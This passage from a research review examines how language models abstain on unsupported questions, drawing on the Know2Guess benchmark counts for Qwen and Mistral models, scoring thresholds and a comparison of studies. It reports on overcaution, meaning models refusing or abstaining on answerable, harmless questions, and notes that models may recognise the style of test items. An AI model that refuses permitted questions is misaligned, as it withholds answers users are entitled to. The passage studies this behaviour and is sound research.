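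Weaker abstention is especially a problem for new combinations. Reward training is one of the best ways to teach a model to combine what it knows, but if it never rewards abstaining, it may also make the model more likely to answer when a combination has no known answer.

### Which refusals are unneeded?

*Know2Guess* counts both kinds of mistake. Its test set has 867 questions with known answers and 213 synthetic questions with no supported answer. It also labels abstentions separately from policy refusals. This matters because one very small Qwen model labeled 67% of its responses as policy refusals, although the questions were harmless, and counting those as abstentions would have made a broken model look cautious.

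These are the counts for the three models with the best overall scores:

| | Qwen3.5 9B | Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 419 | 383 | 297 |
| Wrong answers to questions with known answers | 399 | 453 | 258 |
| Abstentions on questions with known answers | 49 | 31 | 312 |
| Answers to unsupported questions | 16 | 13 | 0 |
| Abstentions on unsupported questions | 197 | 200 | 213 |

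Qwen3 abstained on every unsupported question, but about 59% of its abstentions were on questions with known answers. *Know2Guess* calls those abstentions unnecessary and ranks the model third. That label is debatable, because a question can have a known answer that Qwen3 doesn't know.

The threshold formula gives a different ranking. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, Qwen3 scores 39, Qwen3.5 scores 4 and Mistral scores −83. Qwen3 scores higher than Qwen3.5 when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.8 points. Researchers would have to make Qwen3 answer the 312 questions it abstained on, and check which it got right, to tell which abstentions were unneeded.

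The unsupported questions include 75 "recombinations", which join plausible elements in a relation that no source supports. Mistral abstained on 85% of them, compared with 98% of questions about single invented things. Llama 3 8B abstained on none of the recombinations. The published examples use invented names, such as the "Valewick Medal", so they test unfamiliar topics rather than new combinations of familiar concepts.

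The models may also have recognized the style of the unsupported questions. A simple classifier using only words and letter sequences separated them from the other questions with an AUROC of 0.98. Abstention also depended on the prompt. Shorter instructions raised Llama's abstention on unsupported questions from 11% to 73%, while its accuracy on the rest fell from 41% to 37%.

### How close the tests come to new combinations

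None of the main studies checked whether the combinations in its questions were absent from the models' training text. Some come closer than others:

| Study | Closest test to a new combination |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Comparisons and questions that need several facts |
| Damani and colleagues, He and colleagues | Questions that need several facts, some with passages removed |
| Zhang and colleagues | None, since the tests use general factual questions |
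| Shi and colleagues | Math problems with altered or missing conditions |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | False premises and questions with unknown answers |
| *Know2Guess* | Unsupported relations between invented things |

There seem to be no such tests of the newer rewards either. Outside reinforcement learning, *Stick to What You Know* (2026) mixes questions that assume a nonexistent relation between two things with an equal number of answerable questions. This is close to a test of invalid combinations, but it doesn't establish that the combinations are new. The fine-tuning method that refused unanswerable questions most reliably also had the lowest precision, meaning that the largest share of its refusals were unneeded.

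Karmim and colleagues' invented people would allow a stricter test. A model could be asked for the birthday of a withheld person's friend. If it follows the threshold formula, it should decline when it has to answer immediately, but answer when it can work out the date in writing. A model that declined both times would be reacting to newness rather than to its chance of being right.
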